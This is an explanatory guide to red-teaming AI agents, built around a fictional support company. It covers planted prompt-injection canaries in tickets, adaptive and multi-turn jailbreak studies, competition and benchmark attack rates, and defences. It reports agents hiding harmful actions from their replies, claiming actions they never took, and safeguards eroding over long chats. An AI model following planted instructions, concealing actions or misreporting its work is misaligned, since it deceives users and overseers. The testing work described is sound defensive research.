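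The model has to choose the right tool. Larkfield's ticket system might have one tool for comments that customers can see and another for internal notes. If the model confuses them, Mr Okafor may never hear about Thursday, or a customer may read a remark meant for colleagues. Some test requests should need no tool. If Priya asks what she could say to Mr Okafor, she wants a suggestion, and posting it would be an error.

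An AI system can call the right tool with the wrong details. Larkfield has two customers named Okafor. If the system uses the wrong one's ticket number, the call is still valid and the software will run it. Test data therefore needs near-duplicates of this kind. Testers can require an exact match for the ticket number and let the wording of the message vary.

OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing permissions by sending calls directly to the component that enforces access, without going through the model. If a tester asks the assistant to edit a ticket that the user isn't allowed to edit, and the assistant declines, this shows only that the model declined that time. The ticket system might have accepted the call if the model had sent it.

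When an action needs human approval, the tester checks that it waits for approval and that the action carried out is the one the person saw. At Larkfield, the assistant should have no way to send an email before Priya presses send, or to change the recipient afterwards. The reviewers need testing too, and OWASP AI Exchange suggests checking whether urgency, confusing information or a long run of requests leads them to approve something they would normally stop.

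The assistant may mishandle returned text that contains an error message or describes a half-finished job. For example, if the ticket system saves the comment but fails before confirming it, the assistant may post the comment again, or tell Priya that Mr Okafor has not been informed when he has. The returned text may also contain somebody else's instructions. A model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, so testers have to check whether a line in a customer's ticket changes what the assistant does next.

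Testers need to try all of these controls under ordinary conditions before attacking them. Otherwise, as OWASP AI Exchange points out, a tester can't tell whether a control failed under attack or never worked.

### Looking at what changed

Many testing tools were built for chatbots and score only text. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) gives the example of PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit. PyRIT can record and score an agent's statement that it will disable a firewall, but it does not by itself observe tool calls, so it can't show whether the agent disabled it. The Alliance, an industry body, recommends recording the tool calls and comparing them with what the model said.

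An assistant may report posting a comment that it never posted, so Priya will assume the customer knows about Thursday. It may also do something that it leaves out of its reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of concealment. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent mail. In the successful attack shown, the agent marks a message about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of an otherwise normal summary. The record of tool calls would reveal this, but the researchers think such records are too long and complex for most people to inspect effectively.

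Larkfield's testers could instead automate the inspection by running each task in a copy of the ticket system and using software to compare its contents before and after. Priya's request should add one new comment to one ticket, and any other change counts as a failure even if the reply is good.

The testers would still need the record of calls, because the ticket system may have blocked a harmful one. Nothing in the ticket system would then have changed, but the testers would know from the record that the model had followed the wrong instruction and that only the permission check had prevented harm. OWASP AI Exchange adds that testers should confirm that the agent can't suppress or alter this record.

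Testers also need to check the agent's reply, because it can do harm that a check for changed records would miss. In one type of attack in AgentRedBench, a 2026 benchmark for business software, every tool call is legitimate and the harm comes from an attacker's link that the agent copies into its summary.

### Placing test content where the assistant will read it

IMDA sets out the usual procedure for testing indirect prompt injection. Testers map the outside sources the product reads, place test content in them, run ordinary tasks that lead the product to read it, and observe whether the product treats the content as data rather than instructions. IMDA describes this as part of wider cybersecurity testing, not a replacement for specialist work.

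At Larkfield, the map would include the mailbox, the saved files, the web form for tickets and the comments on them. The test content can be harmless. For example, a test ticket might contain an instruction for any AI that reads it to add a made-up reference number to the ticket. No ordinary task would produce that number, so it serves as a canary. A tester then signs in as a support worker, asks the AI for a summary of the day's tickets, and looks for the number in the reply and in the ticket system.

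It helps to run the same summary without the planted text, to see what the assistant normally does. Testers should also request the planted action openly, as the user. If the assistant cannot add a reference number even when Priya asks for one, its failure to add one for an attacker is not evidence that it resists injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the same precaution in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, where researchers can give the agent the attacker's task as though it came from the user.

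Some instructions in outside text are legitimate. A customer may write "please ring before you deliver", and Priya may want the assistant to put that in the delivery notes. According to *StepGuard* (2026), a newer benchmark called AgentDyn includes helpful instructions from third parties for this reason. An assistant that ignored every instruction in a ticket would do well in a test made up only of attacks, but it would annoy many customers by ignoring their legitimate requests.

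When it is hard to send test content through the real sources, IMDA allows testers to supply text that imitates what the product would have read. This is quicker, but it can bypass filters. As with retrieved documents, OWASP AI Exchange prefers testing through the real sources, with the permissions and settings used in production. It also says testers should report how often each failure recurred over several runs.

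### Measuring usefulness as well as security

A team could stop every indirect injection by cutting off the assistant's access to tickets. To show what such a defence costs, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, proposed three measures:

- Usefulness without attack is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- Usefulness under attack is the share of attacked test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
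- The attack success rate is the share of attacked test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The two figures for attacked cases need not add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a planted instruction confuses Larkfield's assistant so badly that it does not produce the summary. The attacker has failed, but Priya still has no summary. This failure lowers only the figure for usefulness under attack.

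AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a team chat service, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's. Small programs check the outcome by examining the simulated accounts, for example to see whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that misleads the agent might also mislead the judge.

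In the 2024 results, which are now dated, models completed fewer than 66 per cent of the tasks without any attack, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25 per cent of cases. Most models lost between 10 and 25 percentage points of usefulness under attack. The more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weak ones often couldn't complete the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the instruction. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless the model's usefulness is also reported.

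Researchers have extended AgentDojo to more than 900 combinations of tasks, and *StepGuard* was still using it in August 2026. AgentDojo's designers did not intend its list of attacks to be fixed, because they thought it was easy to build a defence that stops a given attack but fails against the next one.

### What happens when attackers adapt

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed how much more often attacks can succeed when they are developed for a specific model. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests, on an extended version of AgentDojo, of agents running the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded in 11 per cent of cases. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks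 against this model, and the strongest succeeded in 81 per cent of cases.

The testers developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and measured them on others that they had set aside, so the attacks were not merely fitted to the test questions. The attacks also worked in the bank, the travel agency and the chat service, so a real attacker might succeed without knowing much about the product. The 11 per cent figure described the model's resistance to old attacks, and the 81 per cent figure was closer to what a determined attacker could have achieved, so the increase does not mean that the model had become less safe.

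CAISI also separately tested five things an attacker might want, from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's largest files. The average success rate was 57 per cent, but the rate varied widely by task. The agent often ran a malicious program, which is alarming because doing so can enable many further attacks. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often but would be far more damaging than an email to a stranger. An average gives all five tasks the same weight, so Larkfield would do better to report customer-visible comments separately from changes of status.

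When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attack had an independent 57 per cent chance of success on each attempt, the rate after 25 attempts would have been practically 100 per cent, so some attacks must have failed almost every time. For the others, testing a single attempt understated the risk from an attacker who can send more than one email.

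### What large numbers of attackers found

Public competitions produce far more ideas than one team can. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated products. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Automated judges scored the attempts first, and participants could appeal to government experts.

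Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, and direct attacks 5.7 per cent. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8 against 4.2 per cent. For leaks of confidential information, the rates were 29.8 and 7.8 per cent. Participants chose which scenarios and methods to try, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the difference is large enough to suggest that teams that test only what users type could miss serious weaknesses.

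Zou and colleagues collected 4,700 of the strongest attacks into a benchmark and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt for each kind of violation, the models failed on between 20 and 60 per cent of the kinds tested. After 10 to 100 attempts, most had failed on nearly all of them. The attacks had all worked against at least one model before, so these failure rates apply to a well-prepared attacker. More capable models were not consistently more robust, so a company can't count on its next model upgrade to solve the problem.

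The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed made success harder by requiring the agent, in most of the 41 scenarios, to take the harmful action and also give a reply that revealed nothing about it. A program checked the tool calls, and a language model judged the reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

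Participants could see the conversation so far and knew the exact action they were trying to cause, advantages that a real attacker would usually lack. But they had only one turn to influence the agent. The researchers regard the rates as an upper limit for one-turn attacks.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, while the reverse was not true. A team will therefore learn more by testing a weaker model with attacks collected from a more robust one than by doing the opposite. The organisers have continued the competition, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

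### Tests on business software

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) comes closest to Larkfield's situation. It simulates 24 business integrations, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and the ticket systems Jira and Zendesk. In each of its 215 scenarios, an employee makes a reasonable request that leaves a detail open, such as whom to notify, and text in one of the integrations is written to settle it in the attacker's favour. The agent is already supposed to write to somebody, so checking only whether it may send email would not catch the attack.

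A language model wrote new attack text for each run and could revise it up to four times after learning the result of the previous attempt. Attacks succeeded at least partly in 32 per cent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of eight models. The rate was between 64 and 73 per cent for three GPT-5.4 models, between 79 and 81 per cent for three Gemini models, and 79.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

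These rates are higher than a random selection of scenarios would give, because Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidates and kept only those in which an attack on Haiku had at least partly worked. They rely more on the order of the models than on the percentages. Haiku's place in that order is also doubtful, because they chose scenarios in which it had failed. They attribute the gap between Haiku and Sonnet to safety training, but some of it probably comes from this selection.

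Results for a single model also varied between integrations. Attacks on GPT-5.4 worked in 80 per cent of the scenarios for Slack, 55 per cent for Jira, 25 per cent for Gmail and none for the project tool Asana. Each integration had only 9 to 12 scenarios, so the figures are rough. Still, Larkfield could not assume that a result for email held for tickets, and it would also need tests that span both. In 50 further scenarios, text that the agent read in one integration was meant to influence what it wrote in another, and attacks on Haiku worked in 68 per cent of them.

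The most encouraging result came from requests that set explicit limits. When the user said to update only a ticket's description and leave every other field alone, attempts to change another field succeeded in at most 2 per cent of cases on any model. Dingeto and Leeney included few such cases, but Larkfield can easily check the result on its own assistant.

### What developers report, and why the figures cannot be ranked

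Developers publish their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports figures from OpenAI's August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card. The largest version, Sol, failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks written by an automated red-teaming model. As in the 2025 competition, attacks placed in content the agent reads succeeded more often than attacks in the user's messages. These indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna.

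OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when users make harmful requests of an agent. That result does not show how well the model resists text planted by an outsider. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings, and the same is true of injection tests.

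In Anthropic's tests, the success rate of attacks varied widely with the setting. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded without those safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

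A later model did much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a page that reproduces figures from Anthropic's April 2026 card, reports that attacks on Mythos Preview in the computer-use tests succeeded on a single attempt about 0.4 per cent of the time. In a web browser without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 1 of 148 cases, compared with 80 per cent for Opus 4.6. With only 148 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 4 per cent. Anthropic has kept testing this in newer models, and its November card for Mythos 5.2, reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), has a section on prompt injection in agents. The competition and AgentRedBench provide results from outside Google for its Gemini models.

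It is tempting to put all these percentages in order, but they measure different things.

| Test | Who or what attacked | What the percentage counts | Result for indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hijacking tests, January 2025 | Specialists targeting one model | Test cases, with one attempt each | 81% for the strongest new attack |
| Public competition, 2025 | Almost 2,000 people | User sessions | 27.1% on average |
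| Follow-up competition, published 2026 | 464 people | Attempts, most of which also needed a clean reply | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| AgentRedBench, 2026 | A language model with up to five attempts | Scenarios, including partial successes | 32% to 81% |
| GPT-5.6, August 2026 | OpenAI's own tests | Attempts, averaged over several settings | 2.94% to 3.77% |

The gap between GPT-5.6 Luna's 2.94 per cent and Sonnet 4.6's 32 per cent is no evidence that Luna is safer. Sonnet faced scenarios that the researchers had selected because attacks worked, and the attacker had several tries at each. Even within one competition, the rate depends heavily on what is counted. Dividing the 62,000 successes in the 2025 competition by its 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4 per cent. Zou and colleagues report 12.7 per cent overall because they define the rate by user sessions, and a session can presumably contain many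 attempts.

Tests also differ in the safeguards around the model and in whether it can reason at length before acting. Dziemian and colleagues turned extended reasoning off for most of the models they compared. A fair comparison needs the same scenarios, attackers, number of attempts, safeguards and scoring. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were tested on the same computer-use tasks, so their results can support a claim of progress. To choose between two suppliers, Larkfield would have to test both models in its own product.

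### Defences and what they cost

Narrower permissions limit the damage when an attacker steers an agent. A January 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists least privilege (giving a program only the access it needs) among the measures organisations have begun to use for agents. For example, Larkfield's assistant might be allowed to comment only on the ticket Priya has open. An instruction planted in that ticket could then not affect any other ticket, even if the model followed it.

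Priya would notice the drawback as soon as she wanted to update ten tickets about the same delayed shipment. Someone also has to maintain the permissions as jobs change, and a team tired of complaints may widen them again. Permissions also can't stop an agent from misusing an action it needs, for example by replying to the wrong customer.

To guard against that failure, Dingeto and Leeney suggest that ordinary software take the reply address from the original message, so the model never chooses it. This is a strong protection for routine replies, but it also blocks legitimate requests from customers for Larkfield to write to a colleague instead. A person would have to handle those requests.

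Another approach keeps untrusted content apart from the agent's decisions. Some designs prevent the planning component from reading outside text. Others put a filter between the tool and the model. In the original AgentDojo experiments, adding a detector reduced the attack success rate to 8 per cent.

Dingeto and Leeney built a filter and tested it on scenarios in which attacks had worked at least once. It reduced the attack success rate for three models from 86–88 per cent to about 11 per cent. The filter took about 39 milliseconds to read each tool result, a delay users would not notice. It wrongly flagged none of 110 genuine results, but with a sample of that size, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7 per cent. At that rate, an assistant that read 200 genuine tool results a day would lose about five of them.

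That is an impressive result from researchers at StackOne, a company with a commercial interest in integrations. Its main limitation is that they reran the same attacks with the filter switched on, so the attacker had no chance to adapt to it. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive testing has defeated defences whose reported attack success rate on fixed tests was zero. Larkfield should treat a filter as a way to reduce the number of successful attacks, and keep its permissions narrow enough to limit the harm from those that still succeed.

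IMDA explains that lowering the score at which a filter blocks text will catch more attacks but also block more harmless messages. Strict separation can also block harmless requests. If the part of the assistant that plans the work never receives the customer's request to ring before delivery, it can't plan the call.

Human approval suits actions that are hard to undo. Larkfield could let the assistant change a ticket's status freely but require a staff member to approve any comment that a customer can see. If there are 100 such comments a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, approvals would take 50 minutes a day. If staff spend less time than that, they are probably not reading the comments properly. The approval screen should show the actual recipient and text from the tool call. A model-written summary is not enough, because an agent that leaves a harmful action out of its final reply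 could leave it out of the summary too.

Each defence needs testing on ordinary tasks as well as attacks. *StepGuard*, for example, reports both attack success and task completion for an agent with a filter in front of its tools. Dingeto and Leeney also describe a joint score, which gives credit only when the attack fails and the agent finishes its task. An assistant that refused to open any ticket would have an ideal attack success rate of 0%, but its joint score would also be zero.

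## Testing multi-turn conversations

Larkfield's assistant may handle Priya's first request well and her fifth one badly, even if the fifth is no harder. The model receives the earlier exchange along with each new message, so something in that exchange may have caused the failure. A test that sends only one message can't find this kind of failure.

### What carries over between turns

The application resends the user's messages, the model's own answers, retrieved text and tool results, and some products add notes from previous sessions.

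Each part of the conversation history can cause a different error. A user may say at the start that no reply should mention the customer's unpaid bill, and the model may break that rule ten messages later. The model may guess a delivery date in its second answer and treat it as a fact in its sixth. A policy passage that was right for one question may be wrong for the next. Tool results go out of date, so the history may still show a ticket as open after a colleague has closed it. If the application replaces a long conversation with a summary, the summary may leave out the rule about the bill.

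When a test fails at the sixth turn, testers need the full text the model received at that turn. If that text contains a guessed date, they can correct it, rerun the turn several times and see whether the failure goes away.

| Failure | Example at Larkfield | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards weaken under gradual pressure | A technician keeps returning to a colleague's absence until the assistant mentions an operation | Compare hostile conversations with single hostile messages |
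| The model loses track of the task without any hostility | Priya gives the details of a refund over four messages, and the draft leaves one out | Give the same details in one message and in several |
| Material from one session or user affects another | An answer to one employee includes something a colleague typed | Put a canary in one account and ask about it from another |

These failures need different fixes. Training the model to refuse more firmly would not help with Priya's refund, and even a model that refuses correctly every time could leak data if the application mixed up two employees' histories.

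### Safeguards under gradual pressure

After a refusal, attackers can rephrase the request or give a new reason for it. They can also start with acceptable requests and move in small steps towards one that the model would have refused at the outset.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models, which customers can use but not download. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's answers. Both work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and would benefit if companies decided they needed more testing. The table gives attack success rates for nine of the models.

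| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The other six models, four from Anthropic and two small versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12 and 16 per cent.

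The models ranked very differently in single-turn and multi-turn tests. Nova 2 Lite had the fourth-highest single-turn rate but the lowest multi-turn rate. GPT-5.4 resisted nearly every single-turn prompt but had the sixth-highest multi-turn rate, about twice that of its two smaller versions. A buyer who looked only at single-turn results would have chosen GPT-5.4 over Nova 2 Lite. Turning on reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers, halved Grok's multi-turn rate, so a company that turns it off to save money needs to rerun its tests.

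All three of Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks much better in conversations than on single prompts. Extra turns alone should not make attacks so much less successful, so the two sets of attacks probably also differed in wording, subject or difficulty. The table is good evidence that the two tests measure different things, but it doesn't show how much the extra turns contributed.

Conley and Chang counted successes per attack. The conversations contained an average of 4.8 attacks each, so the share of conversations with at least one success was probably higher than these rates. They tested the models without the instructions and filters of a finished product. They used only about 466 multi-turn attacks on each model, so differences of two or three percentage points could be due to chance.

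An independent study supports Cisco's main conclusion but found a much smaller change in the models' ranking. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested eight models on 500 conversations of three messages each. In the first message, a fictional patient with a serious condition says they plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for advice about medication. The patient then asks two more questions with the same aim. A language model drafted the conversations, and the researchers and two physicians reviewed them. Every model received the same fixed questions, so no attacker adapted to the answers.

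The models gave unsafe advice in 26.4 per cent of first answers, 63.0 per cent of second answers and 53.1 per cent of third answers. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe answer, 61.4 per cent later included an unsafe one. That share ranged from 24.4 per cent for Grok 4.3 to 96.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scoring looks reliable because the automated judge agreed with two physicians on 94.3 per cent of the answers in a sample of 400 conversations.

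Models' first answers still predicted fairly well which models would stay safe in later turns. When Jamil and Schmitt ranked the models by how often a conversation that started safe became unsafe, only 4 of the 28 pairs of models changed order. Rankings changed more in Cisco's tests, which may be partly because Cisco used different attacks for its single-turn and multi-turn tests.

### More turns are also more attempts

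A long conversation gives an attacker more chances, so a higher success rate does not prove that the conversation weakened the safeguards. Suppose Larkfield's assistant discloses something in response to 3 per cent of single hostile messages. Someone who sends ten such messages has a greater than 3 per cent chance of getting at least one disclosure, even if the assistant retains nothing between messages.

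A fair comparison gives both formats the same number of attempts. Larkfield could choose 100 pieces of protected information and allow ten messages for each. The tester would send all ten in one conversation in the first version and start a new conversation for each message in the second, but may still learn from earlier refusals. If the assistant leaks 30 of the 100 items in the first version and 12 in the second, the conversation history probably made the assistant easier to attack. If it leaks 30 in both, the number of attempts is enough to explain the leaks. The comparison is never perfect, because a follow-up such as "and the other one?" makes no sense in a new conversation, and rewriting it changes the test.

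The answer affects what Larkfield should fix. If the cause is the conversation history, starting a fresh conversation or reminding the model of its rules may help. If the cause is the number of attempts, Larkfield could limit how often someone can retry after a refusal. The risk to the company is the same either way, so it still needs the figure for complete conversations.

Cisco's study describes no step to equalise the number of attempts between single-turn and multi-turn tests. Each rate in *TAF-MED* counts one answer per conversation, so the rise from 26.4 to 63.0 per cent doesn't come from counting more attempts. However, the second question was worded differently from the first and might have drawn more unsafe answers even if asked on its own. *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed one single-turn and one multi-turn attempt for each harmful aim and still found more failures in the multi-turn attempts,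 though each of these contains several messages.

*APort Vault* (2026) tested whether AI agents authorise payments they should not, using nearly equal numbers of single-turn and multi-turn attempts. At the middle three difficulty levels, 10 of about 38,000 single-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 130 of about 36,000 multi-turn attempts. Most of this difference came from one category, which involved forged receipts and accounted for 112 of the 130 multi-turn successes. The other categories together had 9 single-turn successes and 18 multi-turn ones.

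The benchmark covers only payments and counts an attack as successful only if the payment goes through, so its low rates are weak evidence about conversations in general. But it shows that one technique can account for almost the whole difference between the two formats, so Conley and Chang's advice to publish results for each type of attack is sensible. In their own study, average success rates ranged from 20.0 per cent for gradual escalation to 29.9 per cent for role play. Within every type of attack, the differences between models were far larger than that gap of 9.9 percentage points.

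*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, recommends fixing the number of attempts before testing begins. Otherwise a tester could try many different numbers and report the one with the most striking result. The survey also warns against combining single-attempt, repeated-attempt and multi-turn rates into one score, because they measure different things.

### Losing track without an attacker

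Priya rarely gives the assistant everything in one message, though she isn't trying to mislead it. She asks for a refund letter, then remembers that the customer has two printers, and adds that only one of them was late. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when users give information piece by piece.

Researchers took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces. The first piece stated the general aim, and each later piece added a detail. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one arithmetic problem, the simulated user first asked only how long a boy would need to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages revealed how many snowballs he could make in an hour, how many he wanted and how fast they melted. The researchers ran every instruction ten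 times on each of 15 models, and the full experiment included more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

Splitting an instruction might lose some of its meaning, so Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a list. The models kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording did little damage. When the same pieces arrived over several turns, performance fell by an average of 39 per cent, and it fell for every model on every task. In the task closest to Larkfield's ticket updates, writing calls to outside software, GPT-4.1's score fell from 94.7 to 62.9 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 95.4 to 33.3 per cent.

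A model's average score can fall because the model has become less able or less reliable. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues compared the ten runs of each instruction. They measured ability by the score at the 90th percentile, roughly what the model achieves when a conversation goes well. They measured unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, roughly the difference between a good run and a bad one.

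Ability fell by only 16 per cent, but unreliability rose by 112 per cent. In the split conversations, good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average. The models could often still do the task, but their success in a particular conversation depended much more on chance. A tester who tried each split instruction once and saw it succeed would therefore have learned very little about how reliably the models could do it.

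The researchers traced the problem to several behaviors. Models proposed a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that answer after the missing details arrived. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and wrote long answers that introduced further assumptions. The two reasoning models did no better than the others. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

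GPT-4o scored 93.0 per cent when it received complete instructions at once and 59.1 per cent when they were split across messages. Repeating all the details in a final message raised the split score to 76.6 per cent, but this is hard to arrange because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Repeating everything so far at each turn is more realistic, and raised the score to 65.3 per cent. Setting the model's randomness to its minimum made its results much more reliable when the instructions were complete, but helped far less when they were split.

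The conversations were simulated, and the simulated user revealed exactly one fact per message, which few people do. Laban and colleagues still think their results understate the problem, because the simulated user always supplied everything the model needed and stayed on topic. That is plausible, but a real user might also notice an early mistake and correct it, which the simulated user was not designed to do.

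The cause is disputed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the model misinterprets what the user wants and has not lost any underlying ability. They report that a method for correcting this considerably reduced the drop in performance. The two accounts partly agree, since Laban and colleagues also found only a modest loss of ability. If Liu and colleagues are right, Larkfield's assistant would benefit from stating its understanding of a request before it drafts the letter.

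Chen, Wu and Leskovec write in *Found in Conversation* (2026) that even the leading models still do worse when information arrives gradually. They trained small models to respond to an instruction split across several turns as if it had been given all at once, and the models recovered 92 to 100 per cent of their single-turn performance. This is encouraging, but the largest of these models had only 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), probably far fewer than the leading models have.

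*EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026) tested eight models on 150 five-turn tasks in which a user asks for an on-screen interface and then requests changes. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 74.9 per cent of turns, but it passed all five turns in only 37.3 per cent of tasks. GPT-5.5 passed all five in 21.3 per cent. Both models now have successors. The benchmark has no single-message version of the same tasks, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the conversation. Larkfield could measure that more directly by taking 50 real requests, removing the personal details, and giving each to its assistant twice, once in a single message and once split across several.

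### Measuring failure by turn

Suppose Priya's first message tells the assistant not to mention a customer's unpaid bill in any reply to him, and she then asks for five drafts, one per turn. Testers run this conversation ten times and fail any draft that mentions the bill.

| Conversation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
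| 2 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** |
| 5 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| 6 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 7 | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| 8 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| 9 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 10 | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Failures | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

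Seven of the 50 drafts fail, an average of 14 per cent, but six of the ten conversations contain at least one failure, and four of the ten final drafts mention the bill. A test that stopped after two turns would have found no failures. The average would be the same if the seven failures were spread evenly over the five turns, but the likely cause would be different. Ten conversations are too few for a reliable estimate, but the pattern would be a good reason to run more of them, and longer ones.

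The bottom row of the table shows failure by turn. Testers can also calculate the hazard rate, which is the share of conversations with no earlier failure that fail at a given turn. It is two of nine at turn 4 and three of seven at turn 5, so the risk is rising even for conversations that have gone well so far. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses the hazard rate to examine whether safety training can delay failures or prevent them altogether.

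The number of turns until the first failure is useful for deciding how long a test should be, but it must be interpreted carefully when some conversations never fail. The six conversations that fail here first do so at turn 4.3 on average. That average excludes the four conversations that never fail, and it would be the same if there were 400 of them.

The average number of turns before a model first complies with a harmful request does not show how often it complies, because the average covers only the runs in which the attack eventually worked. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety tests, points out this limitation. It reports averages of 5.8 turns of gradual escalation for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6.9 for GPT-4o. Those averages could be the same if Claude had complied in 5 of 200 runs and GPT-4o in 150 of 200. Testers should always report the number of conversations in which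 the model never complied alongside this measure.

Testers should also check that a failure in a multi-turn test depended on the conversation. At the fifth level of *APort Vault*, 51.6 per cent of the multi-turn outcomes were payments that went through on the first turn.

Recovery is the share of failures after which the system returns to acceptable behaviour. Three of the conversations in the table fail before the last turn, and two of those recover on the turn after the failure. The other three fail at turn 5, when the test ends, so nobody knows whether they would have recovered. In *TAF-MED*, 495 (about 20 per cent) of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second answer had a safe third answer. Jamil and Schmitt still count those conversations as failures, because the patient has already received the unsafe advice.

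The same is true at Larkfield if Priya has sent the draft. A good recovery would include telling her that the previous draft mentioned the bill, and testers should score that separately from whether the next draft leaves the bill out.

### What OpenAI has changed in long conversations

Some people's conversations with chatbots run much longer than five turns. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT correctly refers a user to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. The admission is credible because it was not in OpenAI's interest, but OpenAI gave no failure rate and did not specify how long a conversation has to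 be before the safeguards become less reliable.

A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that some sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models, which the company had found to follow safety guidelines more consistently. In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new test set of long conversations chosen for being likely to cause failures. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained more than 95 per cent reliable in longer conversations.

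The next changes dealt with risk that becomes clear only gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that the company trained ChatGPT to use earlier warning signs when interpreting a later request. In internal tests with long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI also found no meaningful loss of quality in ordinary conversations. This check matters because a model that treated every sad remark as an emergency would do well on the other tests.

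The figures from October and May don't show a trend. Models that were already 95 per cent reliable could not have improved by 50 per cent on the same test, so the cases in May must have been different or harder. OpenAI also doesn't give a starting point for the improvement, which could be a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90.

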